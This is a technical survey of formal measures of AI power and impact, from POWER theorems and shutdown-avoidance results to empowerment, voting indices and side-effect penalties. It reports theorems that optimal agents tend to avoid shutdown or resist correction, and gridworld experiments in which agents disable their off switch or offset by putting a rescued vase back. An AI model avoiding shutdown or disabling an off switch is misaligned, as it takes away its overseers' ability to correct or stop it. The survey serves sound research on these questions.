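Suppose a gate leads to a corridor, and the corridor leads to any of nine permanent states. With uniform rewards, the agent gets an average reward of 1/2 in the corridor and 9/10 per step from then on. The POWER of the gate is (1 − γ)/2 + 0.9γ. This is 0.58 when γ is 0.2 and 0.86 when γ is 0.9, while the open room has a POWER of 2/3 at every discount rate. The gate has more POWER than the room when γ is above about 0.42.

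The right γ depends on how much weight the agent gives to future rewards, which a description of the environment doesn't include. Empowerment, an older measure based on how much information an agent's actions carry into its later observations, requires a similar choice of time horizon.

A theorem in the paper shows that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. For a patient agent with γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01, so large differences in POWER come from moves that the agent can't quickly undo.

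### Splitting shutdown

An agent in an MDP chooses an action at every step, even after shutdown, when every action has the same result. Suppose the model also records which of k buttons the agent "pressed" last. Shutdown then consists of k states, and the agent can move from any of them to any other or stay put, although the machine is as inactive as before.

If the k states have independent uniform rewards, the agent chooses the best of them. The largest of k independent uniform numbers averages k/(k + 1), so this is the POWER of shutdown. If the k states always share the same reward, the agent gains nothing by choosing, and the POWER stays at 1/2.

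| Number of shutdown states | POWER with independent rewards | POWER with identical rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 1/2 |

The open room has a POWER of 2/3. If each state's reward is independent, shutdown has the same POWER as the room when we describe shutdown as two states, and more when we describe it as three. If we also split each of the room's states into three, the room's POWER rises to 6/7 and is again higher than shutdown's. The order changes only when we describe one place in more detail than another.

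Optimization power avoids this problem if the copies of an outcome share its original probability. POWER can be repaired similarly by giving the copies of a state the same reward. But we then have to decide which states are copies, which depends on which differences the agent might care about. For example, most goals don't depend on which button a dead machine last pressed, but we could define one that does.

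### Counting permutations

Turner and colleagues try to avoid choosing a single reward distribution. They take any distribution and consider all its permutations, which are the ways of rearranging which states get which rewards. One state has more POWER than another "for most" distributions if, for every starting distribution, at least as many permutations give the first state more POWER as give the second state more.

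In a model that contains only shutdown and the two states of the open room, a reward function with the values 3, 2 and 1 has six permutations. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and one of the room's states gets it in the other four. The reward function that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to both room states has only three different permutations, and a room state gets the 1 in two of them. So the distribution that gave shutdown the maximum POWER is in the minority among its own permutations.

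The general theorem compares the visit distributions available from each starting state. A policy's visit distribution records how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. An agent in the restricted room can stay put or alternate. An agent in the open room can also move to the second state and stay there. If we swap each state of the restricted room with its counterpart in the open room, every visit distribution of the restricted room becomes one of the open room's.

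The theorem is that if state s contains a copy of state t in this sense, s has at least as much POWER as t for most distributions. The copy must come from swapping pairs of states, and it only has to include the visit distributions of t that are strictly best for some reward function. To prove this, let D be a distribution that gives t more POWER than s, and let D′ be the same distribution after the swap.

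1. Under D′, each of the copied options at s is worth what the original was worth at t under D. So s has at least as much POWER under D′ as t has under D.
2. By assumption, t has more POWER than s under D.
3. Swapping twice restores the original rewards, so the first step also works in reverse, and s has at least as much POWER under D as t has under D′.
4. Putting these together, s has more POWER than t under D′.

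The swap therefore turns every distribution that favours t into one that favours s. It never turns two different distributions into the same one, because undoing the swap recovers the original. So at least as many permutations favour s as favour t.

### What the permutation theorem leaves open

The theorem's conclusion that s has more POWER "for most" distributions holds for every discount rate and every reward distribution with bounded rewards. Renaming the states doesn't change it either, so the conclusion is much more invariant than POWER itself.

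The theorem's conclusion is not invariant to state splitting. If we describe shutdown as three states that the agent can move between, shutdown contains a copy of the open room, and the conclusion reverses. With five different reward values, one of the three shutdown states gets the highest value in 60% of the permutations.

Giving the copies identical rewards worked for POWER, but it doesn't work here, because rearranging the rewards can make the copies differ. Suppose the three shutdown states each have a reward of 1, and the room's states have rewards of 2 and 0. There are 20 ways to rearrange these five numbers. The 2 lands in shutdown in 12 of them and in the room in 8, so shutdown wins more often, even though the original reward function treated the copies alike.

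The theorem can fail if we count only the permutations in which the copies still have equal rewards. Suppose each shutdown state has a reward of 2 and the room's two states have rewards of 1 and 0. Only the room's rewards can change places, so shutdown is optimal under every permutation we count. To recover the original result, we have to merge the copies into one state before counting, so we still have to choose the list of states.

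Counting permutations also weights them equally, so "most" in the theorem refers to a count, not a probability. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and later add that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

The theorem also compares only two states at a time. The open room may rank above shutdown under most permutations, and the restricted room may too, but these needn't be the same permutations. So the theorem doesn't show that most permutations give the same order for all three.

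Exact copies are rare outside simple models. If a door in the restricted room sticks 1% of the time and no door in the open room does, the open room may no longer contain an exact copy of the restricted one. Turner and colleagues leave almost symmetric environments to future work. The theorems about natural latents had the same limitation until researchers proved approximate versions.

Measures other than POWER also satisfy a permutation theorem of the same form, because the lemma behind it holds for the average of any increasing function of the optimal value. For example, we could replace the mean with the probability that the agent can get a weighted average reward of at least 0.9. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, the gate with nine states behind it is more powerful than the open room by POWER (0.70 compared with 0.67), but less powerful by this probability (11% compared with 19%). Turner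 and colleagues prove that POWER has several useful properties, such as varying continuously with the discount rate, but not that it is the only measure with them.

### From POWER to avoiding shutdown

A state can have more POWER than another even though optimal agents are less likely to choose it. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. With uniform rewards, the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions and the second for two thirds, because going to the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. POWER depends on how much the agent gains on average, while the chance that an action is optimal depends only on how often it beats the alternatives.

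Turner and colleagues therefore prove separate theorems about optimal actions. One covers agents that maximize only their long-run average reward. If such an agent could stay forever in any of at least two states, then for each of those states, ending up somewhere else is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions, in the permutation sense. Designers often represent shutdown as one such state, so optimal agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown.

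The paper illustrates this with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. A ghost on the left is about to catch the player, while going right keeps thousands of other final states available. Whatever the scoring rule, most permutations of its rewards therefore favour going right.

This conclusion also depends on the list of states. In the paper's version of the game, the "game over" screen shows where everything was when the player died, so each way of dying is a different final state. If the screen were blank, all deaths would lead to the same state. If the ghosts also always caught the player eventually, that blank screen would be the only final state, so an agent that cares only about the long run would have no reason to go right.

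### Agents that aren't optimal

Real systems rarely behave optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the argument for power-seeking holds without optimality, as long as someone can redirect the decision procedure by changing its input.

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let θ be the input to the procedure, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every θ that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. The same pairing argument then shows that at least as many permutations of any θ favour B as favour A.

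If n permutations each switch an agent's choice from A to B and never lead to the same result, at least n times as many permutations favour B as favour A. In a small version of Pac-Man, the three possible outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, so an agent that maximizes utility chooses death. Swapping the utility of death with that of either fruit makes it choose that fruit instead, so at least twice as many permutations favour survival as favour death. If the first move in the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge can be down, up, left, right or a jump, and the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many permutations favour some other action as favour going down.

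The definition covers many kinds of agents, including Boltzmann-rational ones and even agents that minimize utility. It excludes a procedure that always goes down, because changing its reward function doesn't change the result. But a procedure that ignores its input and picks an outcome at random does satisfy the definition. It survives with probability 2/3 in the small Pac-Man game because two of the three listed outcomes are fruit. If we listed death as four outcomes, the same procedure would usually die.

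Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting system. This is more useful in practice because developers do choose the reward function used in training. They speculate that more capable training methods will be easier to retarget, since a useful method can produce systems for many tasks. They also note that a trained system need not pursue its reward function. Rewards adjust a neural network during training, but they don't necessarily determine what the network aims for in new situations.

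### The Dreamland problem

The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the use of these theorems to argue that AI could permanently disempower humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep in different ways. The agent can move between any two Dreamland states in one step, but it can never leave.

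If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. By the permutation theorems, most reward functions then favour Dreamland over both rooms. Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems have two ways to respond, and that both are costly:

- They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But then designers can remove the danger by building a Dreamland and teaching agents about it.
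- They can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are nearly the same and value them alike. But then the number of states tells us little about what the agent will do. If replacing one shutdown state with a thousand makes no difference, the fact that shutdown is a single state can't explain why agents would avoid it.

Dreamland splits states in the world itself instead of in its formal description. In the small model, three harmless states would be enough to exceed the open room's POWER.

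A defender could answer the first point by noting that an agent in Dreamland does no useful work. Developers want systems that complete tasks outside it, so they would train against a preference for Dreamland just as they would against a preference for switching off. Training would then select the minority of reward functions for which Dreamland isn't optimal. This is a good reason to doubt that Dreamland would solve the problem, but it relies on facts about developers rather than the permutation count.

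The best answer to the second point is to count the differences that are likely to affect how well a system's goals are met, instead of counting states. A system trained to run a company or prove theorems probably has goals that distinguish between many outcomes in the outside world but between hardly any ways of counting sheep. Under a reward distribution with these properties, survival offers more of these differences than either shutdown or Dreamland, however finely we describe those two. The conclusion about shutdown can therefore withstand the objection, but it now depends on an assumption about goals that the theorem can't supply. So Thorstad is right that counting states alone establishes little.

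### Do permuted goals tell us anything?

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut down, even though most permutations of those values would have led it to a different outcome.

The permutations would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad doubts that an agent that learns its values reasonably well could easily have done so. His example is a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob, blackmail or murder her. The person values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange these values, 18 make some crime the best choice. Yet the person isn't lucky to be law-abiding, and adding more crimes to the options wouldn't make them more likely to commit one.

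This objection is a strong one against reading "most permutations" as "most agents we are likely to build". Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it, saying that designers don't choose reward functions at random but that it may still be hard to specify one that avoids bad power-seeking.

Retargetability makes the permutations easier to interpret, as different instructions that a developer could give to the same training process, but it doesn't determine how likely each instruction is. The permutation count is most plausible for situations very unlike anything in training, because training may accurately determine how a system ranks familiar outcomes while leaving its ranking of unfamiliar ones close to arbitrary. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the theorems in this direction. Thorstad expects such failures to become rarer as systems train on broader data. Theorems about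 permutations can't resolve this disagreement, because it is an empirical one about how trained systems generalize.

Thorstad also points out that an agent that avoids shutdown need not take power from people. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, but its goal could be saving the whales. He cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might even close off options, since it would leave an agent with fewer others to interact with. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their theorems concern a single agent in a fixed environment, and they say they don't yet understand when seeking POWER takes power from others.

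### Turner's later view

Alexander Turner, lead author on both papers, at first drew strong conclusions from the theorems. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he wrote that the theorems suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". He also predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world, and he put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%.

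He later criticized how the first paper applies to real systems. In his view, it relies heavily on the mistaken idea that a trained agent tries to maximize reward, and the paper on retargetability does so to a lesser degree. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and he has added disclaimers to the first paper. He thinks the retargetability paper is more likely to apply to realistic agents and training processes. By September 2024 he was much less pessimistic about technical alignment, and most of the risk he still saw came from people misusing AI.

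Turner has said that he is still proud of the first paper, and that the later results are informative about the default incentives of decision-makers that choose according to outcomes, such as how many diamonds a decision produces. But he has changed his mind about whether trained systems make decisions this way.

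## Other measures of power, including some with uniqueness theorems

POWER averages over goals, so someone has to choose a distribution of reward functions. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can affect what the agent later observes, and doesn't involve goals.

### Empowerment

The definition treats the world as a communication channel. The agent puts in an action or a sequence of actions, A, and later gets back a sensor reading, S. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, defines an agent's empowerment as the capacity of this channel:

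empowerment = max I(A;S),

where the maximum is over all probability distributions of A. The best distribution serves only to score the agent's situation, and the agent doesn't have to act that way.

In a deterministic world, the actions determine the reading, so H(S|A) is zero and I(A;S) equals H(S). If the agent can bring about k different readings, H(S) is largest when all k are equally likely, so empowerment is log₂ k. For example, a robot that can step north, south, east or west on an open grid can reach four squares, so its empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two of its moves leave it where it is, so it can end up on only three squares and its empowerment is 1.58 bits. Noise lowers empowerment, so a two-way switch that sets a lamp correctly 89% of the time gives half a bit instead of one.

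Renaming or duplicating actions doesn't change empowerment. If the robot can step north with either of two motors, its choice of motor doesn't affect the reading, so it adds no information. MEG, by contrast, changed when we listed the mouse's moves separately for each paw. Splitting states also leaves empowerment unchanged if the agent can't influence the added detail, such as the weather outside.

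Details that the agent can influence do increase empowerment. If the model records which of ten buttons a shut-down machine last "pressed", the machine has log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of empowerment, while the open room with two states gives only 1 bit. If the model has a single shutdown state instead, the machine has 0 bits. Empowerment therefore has the same weakness as POWER with independent rewards, except that empowerment has no upper limit.

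The choice of sensor determines which details count. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that influence adds to empowerment only if the agent can observe it. A robot that can put a cup in any of 100 places on a shelf has 6.6 bits of empowerment if its camera distinguishes all of them, 3.3 bits if the camera distinguishes only ten regions, and zero bits if it is too dark for the camera to distinguish any.

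For continuous quantities, someone must also choose how noisy the sensor is. An agent that could set a lever to any exact position and read it perfectly would have infinite empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the observations to keep empowerment finite.

The amount of noise can change which agent has more empowerment. Suppose one agent controls one lever whose position has a variance of 100, and another controls two levers with a variance of 4 each. By the standard formula for normally distributed noise, each lever contributes ½ log₂(1 + variance/noise variance) bits. With a noise variance of 1, the agent with one lever has 3.3 bits and the agent with two has 2.3. With a noise variance of 0.01, the agent with one lever has 6.6 bits and the agent with two has 8.6.

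### Horizons and paths

Empowerment also requires a time horizon. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) explains that, in a deterministic world, an agent that maximizes empowerment looks for the state from which it can reach the most states "within a preset number of actions". The gate that leads through a corridor to nine permanent states has an empowerment of 0 bits over one step and log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits over two. The open room has 1 bit over either horizon, so the gate ranks below the room for one step and above it for two.

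Choosing a very long horizon doesn't always help. Suppose an agent starts at a hub that leads to two rooms, each of which leads only back to the hub. After an odd number of steps the agent can be in either room, which gives 1 bit, and after an even number it must be at the hub, which gives 0 bits. The value therefore doesn't converge as the horizon grows. Turner and colleagues give a similar example and point out that POWER does converge as γ approaches 1.

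They also give a pair of environments that empowerment doesn't distinguish. In a simple version, an agent passes through one of two black rooms and then one of two red rooms. In the first environment, the choice of black room determines the red room. In the second, the agent chooses each room freely. Empowerment is 1 bit at each step in both environments, because it depends only on where the agent can be at that step. But if every room has an independent reward between 0 and 1, the agent can collect 1.33 on average when it chooses freely and 1.23 when the rooms are linked. POWER is therefore higher in the second environment.

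Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring the information in the agent's whole path might fix this. The linked rooms allow two paths (1 bit) and the unlinked rooms allow four (2 bits). This gives a better answer here, but the definition now also depends on the choice between endpoints and paths.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), by David Abel and colleagues, generalizes empowerment so that it applies to the environment as well as the agent. Plasticity is how much an agent's observations influence its actions. An agent's observations are its environment's outputs, and its actions are the environment's inputs, so swapping the labels "agent" and "environment" reverses the direction of influence. The paper proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that an agent's own plasticity and empowerment can be in tension. Abel and colleagues also speculate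 that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. A thermostat would meet this condition. The paper doesn't show that either quantity is the only reasonable measure of its kind, and nobody seems to have published a uniqueness theorem for empowerment.

### Counting options

In a deterministic world, ranking situations by empowerment means ranking them by the number of outcomes the agent can bring about. Economists who study freedom of choice have a uniqueness theorem for this kind of counting. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, rank sets of options by how much freedom they offer. Counting the options is the only transitive ranking that meets three conditions:

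1. Any two sets with a single option each offer equal freedom.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than either one alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare.

By the first condition, a café menu with only milk offers as much freedom as a menu with only juice. Adding tea and then coffee to both menus preserves this, so {milk, tea, coffee} and {juice, tea, coffee} also offer equal freedom. In general, replacing one drink with another doesn't change how much freedom a menu offers. A series of replacements can turn any menu into any other menu of the same size, so all menus of the same size offer equal freedom.

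By the second condition, {milk, juice} offers more freedom than {milk}. This remains true when the same drinks are added to both menus, too. An extra drink therefore always increases freedom, and the longer of two menus always offers more freedom.

The proof is valid, but Pattanaik and Xu call their own result a "naive principle". A common objection is to the third condition. Suppose one traveller can use only a train and another only a red car. Under the first condition, they have equal freedom. If both also get a blue car, they still have equal freedom under the third condition, although one can now choose between a train and a car and the other only between two colours of car.

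The theorem also doesn't determine what counts as one option. *Freedom* (Ryan 2012), a set of lecture slides on such rankings, starts from a given finite set of options. If we list the red car twice, once for each of two radio stations the driver could play, the traveller has more freedom under the ranking. So the ranking is unique for a given list of options but isn't invariant to splitting an option.

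Counting options doesn't help when there are infinitely many, such as all the combinations of food and clothing a person can afford. For these cases, Pattanaik and Xu (2000) found in *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments* that the type of ranking depends on which plausible conditions one requires.

### Two indices of voting power

Voting theory has two uniqueness theorems that single out different measures of power. Suppose Ana holds 50 shares in a company, Ben holds 49 and Cleo holds 1, and a motion needs 51 votes. It passes if Ana and at least one other shareholder support it.

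The three could join in support in six different orders. In each order, one person's vote brings the total to at least 51. That person is Ana in four orders, Ben in one and Cleo in one, so their scores on the Shapley–Shubik index are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

The Banzhaf index is the probability that a person's vote decides the result when everyone else votes at random. Ana's vote is decisive unless both others vote no, which gives her 3/4. Ben's is decisive only if Ana votes yes and Cleo votes no, which gives him 1/4, and Cleo has 1/4 by the same reasoning. Both indices give Ben and Cleo equal power, although their shareholdings are very different.

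Three conditions hold for both indices:

1. Voters with interchangeable roles have equal power.
2. A voter whose vote never matters has no power.
3. Take any two voting rules. A voter's power under the two rules adds up to the same total as the voter's power under "pass if either rule is met" and "pass if both are met".

These conditions leave only one unknown, the power p(k) of each member of a committee of k people that must be unanimous. The company passes a motion if Ana and Ben agree or if Ana and Cleo agree, and both pairs agree only when all three people do. The third condition therefore gives Ana p(2) + p(2) − p(3), and Ben and Cleo p(2) − p(3) each. We can break down in the same way any rule in which extra support never hurts a motion.

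The indices differ in one more requirement, which determines p(k). If everyone's power must add up to 1, then p(k) = 1/k, which gives the Shapley–Shubik index. Ana gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3.

Suppose instead that when two voters merge into a bloc, the bloc's power must be the sum of theirs, and that a person who decides alone has power 1. Merging two members of a unanimous committee leaves a committee with one fewer member, so 2p(k) = p(k − 1). This gives p(2) = 1/2 and p(3) = 1/4, so Ana gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4, as under the Banzhaf index.

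The difference can change who counts as more powerful. The Shapley–Shubik index ranks Cleo below a member of a four-person committee that must decide unanimously (1/6 against 1/4), while the Banzhaf index ranks her above that member (1/4 against 1/8). People often rescale Banzhaf scores to add up to 1, which puts Cleo lower again (1/5 against 1/4).

A uniqueness theorem therefore lets people who disagree about a formula debate the theorem's conditions instead, and conditions are often easier to judge. For example, someone who thinks of power as a share of a fixed prize has a reason to want the scores to add up to 1, but someone who thinks of it as the chance of changing the result doesn't.

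### Power as the ability to reach goals

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham want AI systems to protect and increase human power, and they designed a measure of that power from a list of desirable properties. They present it in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026).

The measure starts from a list of possible goals, each of which is a set of states that a person might want to reach, and a model of how the person would act when pursuing each goal. The person's capability C for a goal is the probability of reaching it, discounted for delay. Individual power is then

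I = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum is over all the goals and ζ is a number greater than 1. A person who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits.

Because C is a probability, multiplying a goal's rewards by ten can't give that goal more weight, as it can for POWER. The formula also accounts for human mistakes. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with parameter β chooses from k options, each leading to a different goal. Individual power is highest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is about 19 when β = 3 and ζ = 2. Empowerment, by contrast, keeps rising as k grows.

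In 2025 Heitzig and Potham derived only part of the formula. They proved that power must be some increasing function of a sum over goals, then chose the exponent form themselves and called their choice of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary". The 2026 paper replaces these choices with conditions:

| Condition | What follows |
|---|---|
| Power depends only on the list of capabilities, not on which goal has which. It rises continuously with each of them, and a goal with the same capability in two situations doesn't affect how they compare | Power is an increasing function of a sum Σ f(C) |
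| Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing | f(0) = 0 |
| Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | f curves upwards |
| Multiplying every capability by the same factor below 1 doesn't change the ranking | f(C) is a multiple of C^ζ, with ζ > 1 |
| The power from two independent situations adds up | The outer function is a logarithm |

Together, the conditions determine individual power up to a unit and the exponent ζ. This is a uniqueness theorem, but it needs a small correction. Heitzig and Potham also require every state to belong to at least one goal, so some capability always equals 1. The fourth condition in the table compares situations in which every capability has shrunk, but this requirement makes such situations impossible. Requiring only that the person can reach at least one goal with positive probability would be enough.

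### What the desiderata leave open

The exponent ζ can change which of two people has more power. Suppose one person can reach either of two goals for certain, and another has an 80% chance of reaching whichever of three goals they pursue. The first person's sum is 2 for any ζ, while the second person's is 2.15 if ζ = 1.5 but 1.92 if ζ = 2.

Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 because of a symmetry between full control and no control. A person who can choose any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power. If each outcome instead happens with probability 1/k whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which equals −log₂ k only when ζ = 2. This argument gives no reason to choose ζ = 2 to someone who doesn't care about the symmetry.

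Many functions also satisfy the conditions on capability itself. Heitzig and Potham pick the discounted probability because it is the simplest, and describe this choice as pragmatic.

The list of goals matters more. Suppose a person can choose tea or coffee for certain, which gives 1 bit. Now suppose the tea comes in a cup of one of three equally likely colours, and we list tea in each colour as a separate goal. With ζ = 2, the sum is 1 + 3 × (1/3)² = 1.33, so the person's power falls to 0.42 bits although the drinks are the same. Empowerment stays at 1 bit. Individual power would also be invariant to this split with ζ = 1, but the condition that favours more attainable goals, which helps make the formula unique, rules out ζ = 1.

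Heitzig and Potham recognize that a list of goals may contain many variants of some goals and few of others. They suggest making every state a goal instead, which removes the need for a separate list but makes the measure depend on how finely the model divides its states.

Heitzig and Potham make further choices when they combine the power of many people over time. Their parameter ξ controls how strongly the total protects the least powerful. If ξ = 2, no increase in the power of three people who have 1 bit each can make up for another person's fall from 1 bit to 0. The conditions also allow formulas that favour, ignore or penalize inequality between moments, and Heitzig and Potham choose to penalize it because they want AI systems to avoid it. The full objective has six parameters that express value judgments, so the desiderata determine only a family of measures.

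### Influence without attainable goals

An AI system that maximized empowerment could behave very differently from one that maximized individual power. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give an example in which a robot can let a person control one of two things for three steps:

- The person can operate a board of seven switches that don't affect any of their four possible goals. At each step they can flip one switch or none, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment, but they can't reach any goal.
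- The person can reach any one of the four goals for certain. They can do this at any of the three steps or not at all, so there are 13 possible histories and 3.7 bits of empowerment.

A robot that maximizes empowerment chooses the board of switches, while one that maximizes individual power chooses the goals, because the person can then reach four of them instead of none.

In the other direction, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that high individual power ensures a minimum level of empowerment, provided the goals don't overlap. If a person can reliably reach any of four goals, their actions must be able to produce at least four distinguishable histories, so empowerment is at least 2 bits.

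Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. The rank correlation between empowerment and the minimum that individual power guarantees averaged 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The test's design made agreement more likely, because every outcome was a possible goal and there were no useless switches to control.

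## Impact measures: baselines, scales and lists of states

A robot carrying a box across a room may break a vase because its reward omits the vase. Impact measures are meant to penalize such side effects without a list of everything the robot should leave alone. They often start from the same quantities as measures of power, but they measure a change, so they also need a baseline to compare the agent's situation with.

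### A baseline, a deviation and a weight

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate the parts of a penalty that a designer has to choose. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β × d(s; s′),

where s is the state that the agent has reached, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β is a weight. The weight leaves room for damage that the task requires. An omelette requires broken eggs, so the reward for making one should outweigh the penalty for the eggs. The few seconds that a robot saves by walking into a vase should not outweigh the penalty for the vase.

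The most obvious baseline is the starting state, but the world also changes by itself. Suppose a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for it. Suppose instead that the agent's task is to save a vase from falling off the end of the belt. Without the agent the vase would be broken, so the agent receives a penalty for as long as the vase is whole. It can avoid further penalties by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which is known as offsetting.

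*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for each action only once, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. But the comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. Designers can fix this by simulating what would follow from each of the two states if the agent did nothing more, and comparing the results.

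### Reachable states and attainable goals

If we measure deviation by how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, the penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent can't return. An agent that has broken one vase then gets no extra penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, averages over all n states x in the model:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ max(Reach(s′, x) − Reach(s, x), 0).

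Reach(s, x) is the largest expected value of δᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from s to x and δ is a discount factor. If δ = 1, it is the highest probability of ever reaching x. Every state that has become harder to reach adds to the penalty, and newly reachable states don't reduce it, so the agent can't make up for destroying the sushi by putting a vase in its place. A penalty on lost empowerment could miss this swap, because the number of reachable states might not change.

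Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from *Conservative Agency*, uses goals instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted auxiliary reward i that the agent could expect to collect after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

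and the agent receives its task reward minus λ × PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s), where λ is the weight. In the experiments, SCALE(s) was the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅). If the auxiliary rewards are random, this resembles a penalty on changes in the agent's POWER.

Because of the absolute value, AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. Suppose people are about to switch the agent off. If it disables the switch, it can still pursue every auxiliary reward, which is a large gain compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to this gain. The disadvantage is that AUP also discourages an agent from improving things.

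### What the gridworlds showed

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in small grid environments, including the sushi and vase examples. In a third environment, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the shortest path to a goal pushes a box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer path leaves it movable. For each penalty in each environment, they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best score on a measure of what the designer wanted, which was hidden from the agent.

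| Baseline | Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | good | good | pushes box into corner |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | interferes | good | good |
| Starting state | Attainable utility | interferes | good | good |
| Inaction | Unreachability | good | offsets if discounted | pushes box into corner |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | good | offsets, unless undiscounted and losses only | good |
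| Inaction | Attainable utility | good | offsets, less reliably if losses only | good |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | good | good | pushes box into corner |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | good | good | good |
| Stepwise inaction | Attainable utility | good | good | good |

A badly chosen baseline can be worse than no penalty. On a scale where 1 is the best possible performance, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi environment. With the starting state as baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0. Unreachability passed with that baseline only because the agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty never varied.

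Each penalty used the best of eight weights, so a poor weight is unlikely to explain the failures. But the successes depended on the same tuning, and a designer who could already score every side effect would have less need for a general penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five similar environments with 30 random auxiliary rewards, changing one design choice at a time. AUP with the stepwise baseline passed all five tests. With the starting state as baseline, the agent disabled its off switch and stopped a pallet from reaching a person. With the inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt. When it kept the stepwise baseline but penalized only losses, it disabled the off switch. The number of auxiliary rewards mattered less, and five were enough in one environment.

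### A larger test in SafeLife

The gridworlds had dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, which has billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced it as a benchmark for progress on side effects.

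The agent earned rewards for creating grey cells or removing red ones, and green cells did not affect its task reward. The test measured side effects by comparing the final green patterns with those that would have formed without the agent, so the side-effect score itself uses an inaction baseline.

For the first 100,000 steps, the agent moved at random, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which was the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to maximize that reward, and usually another 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

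| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while new yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |

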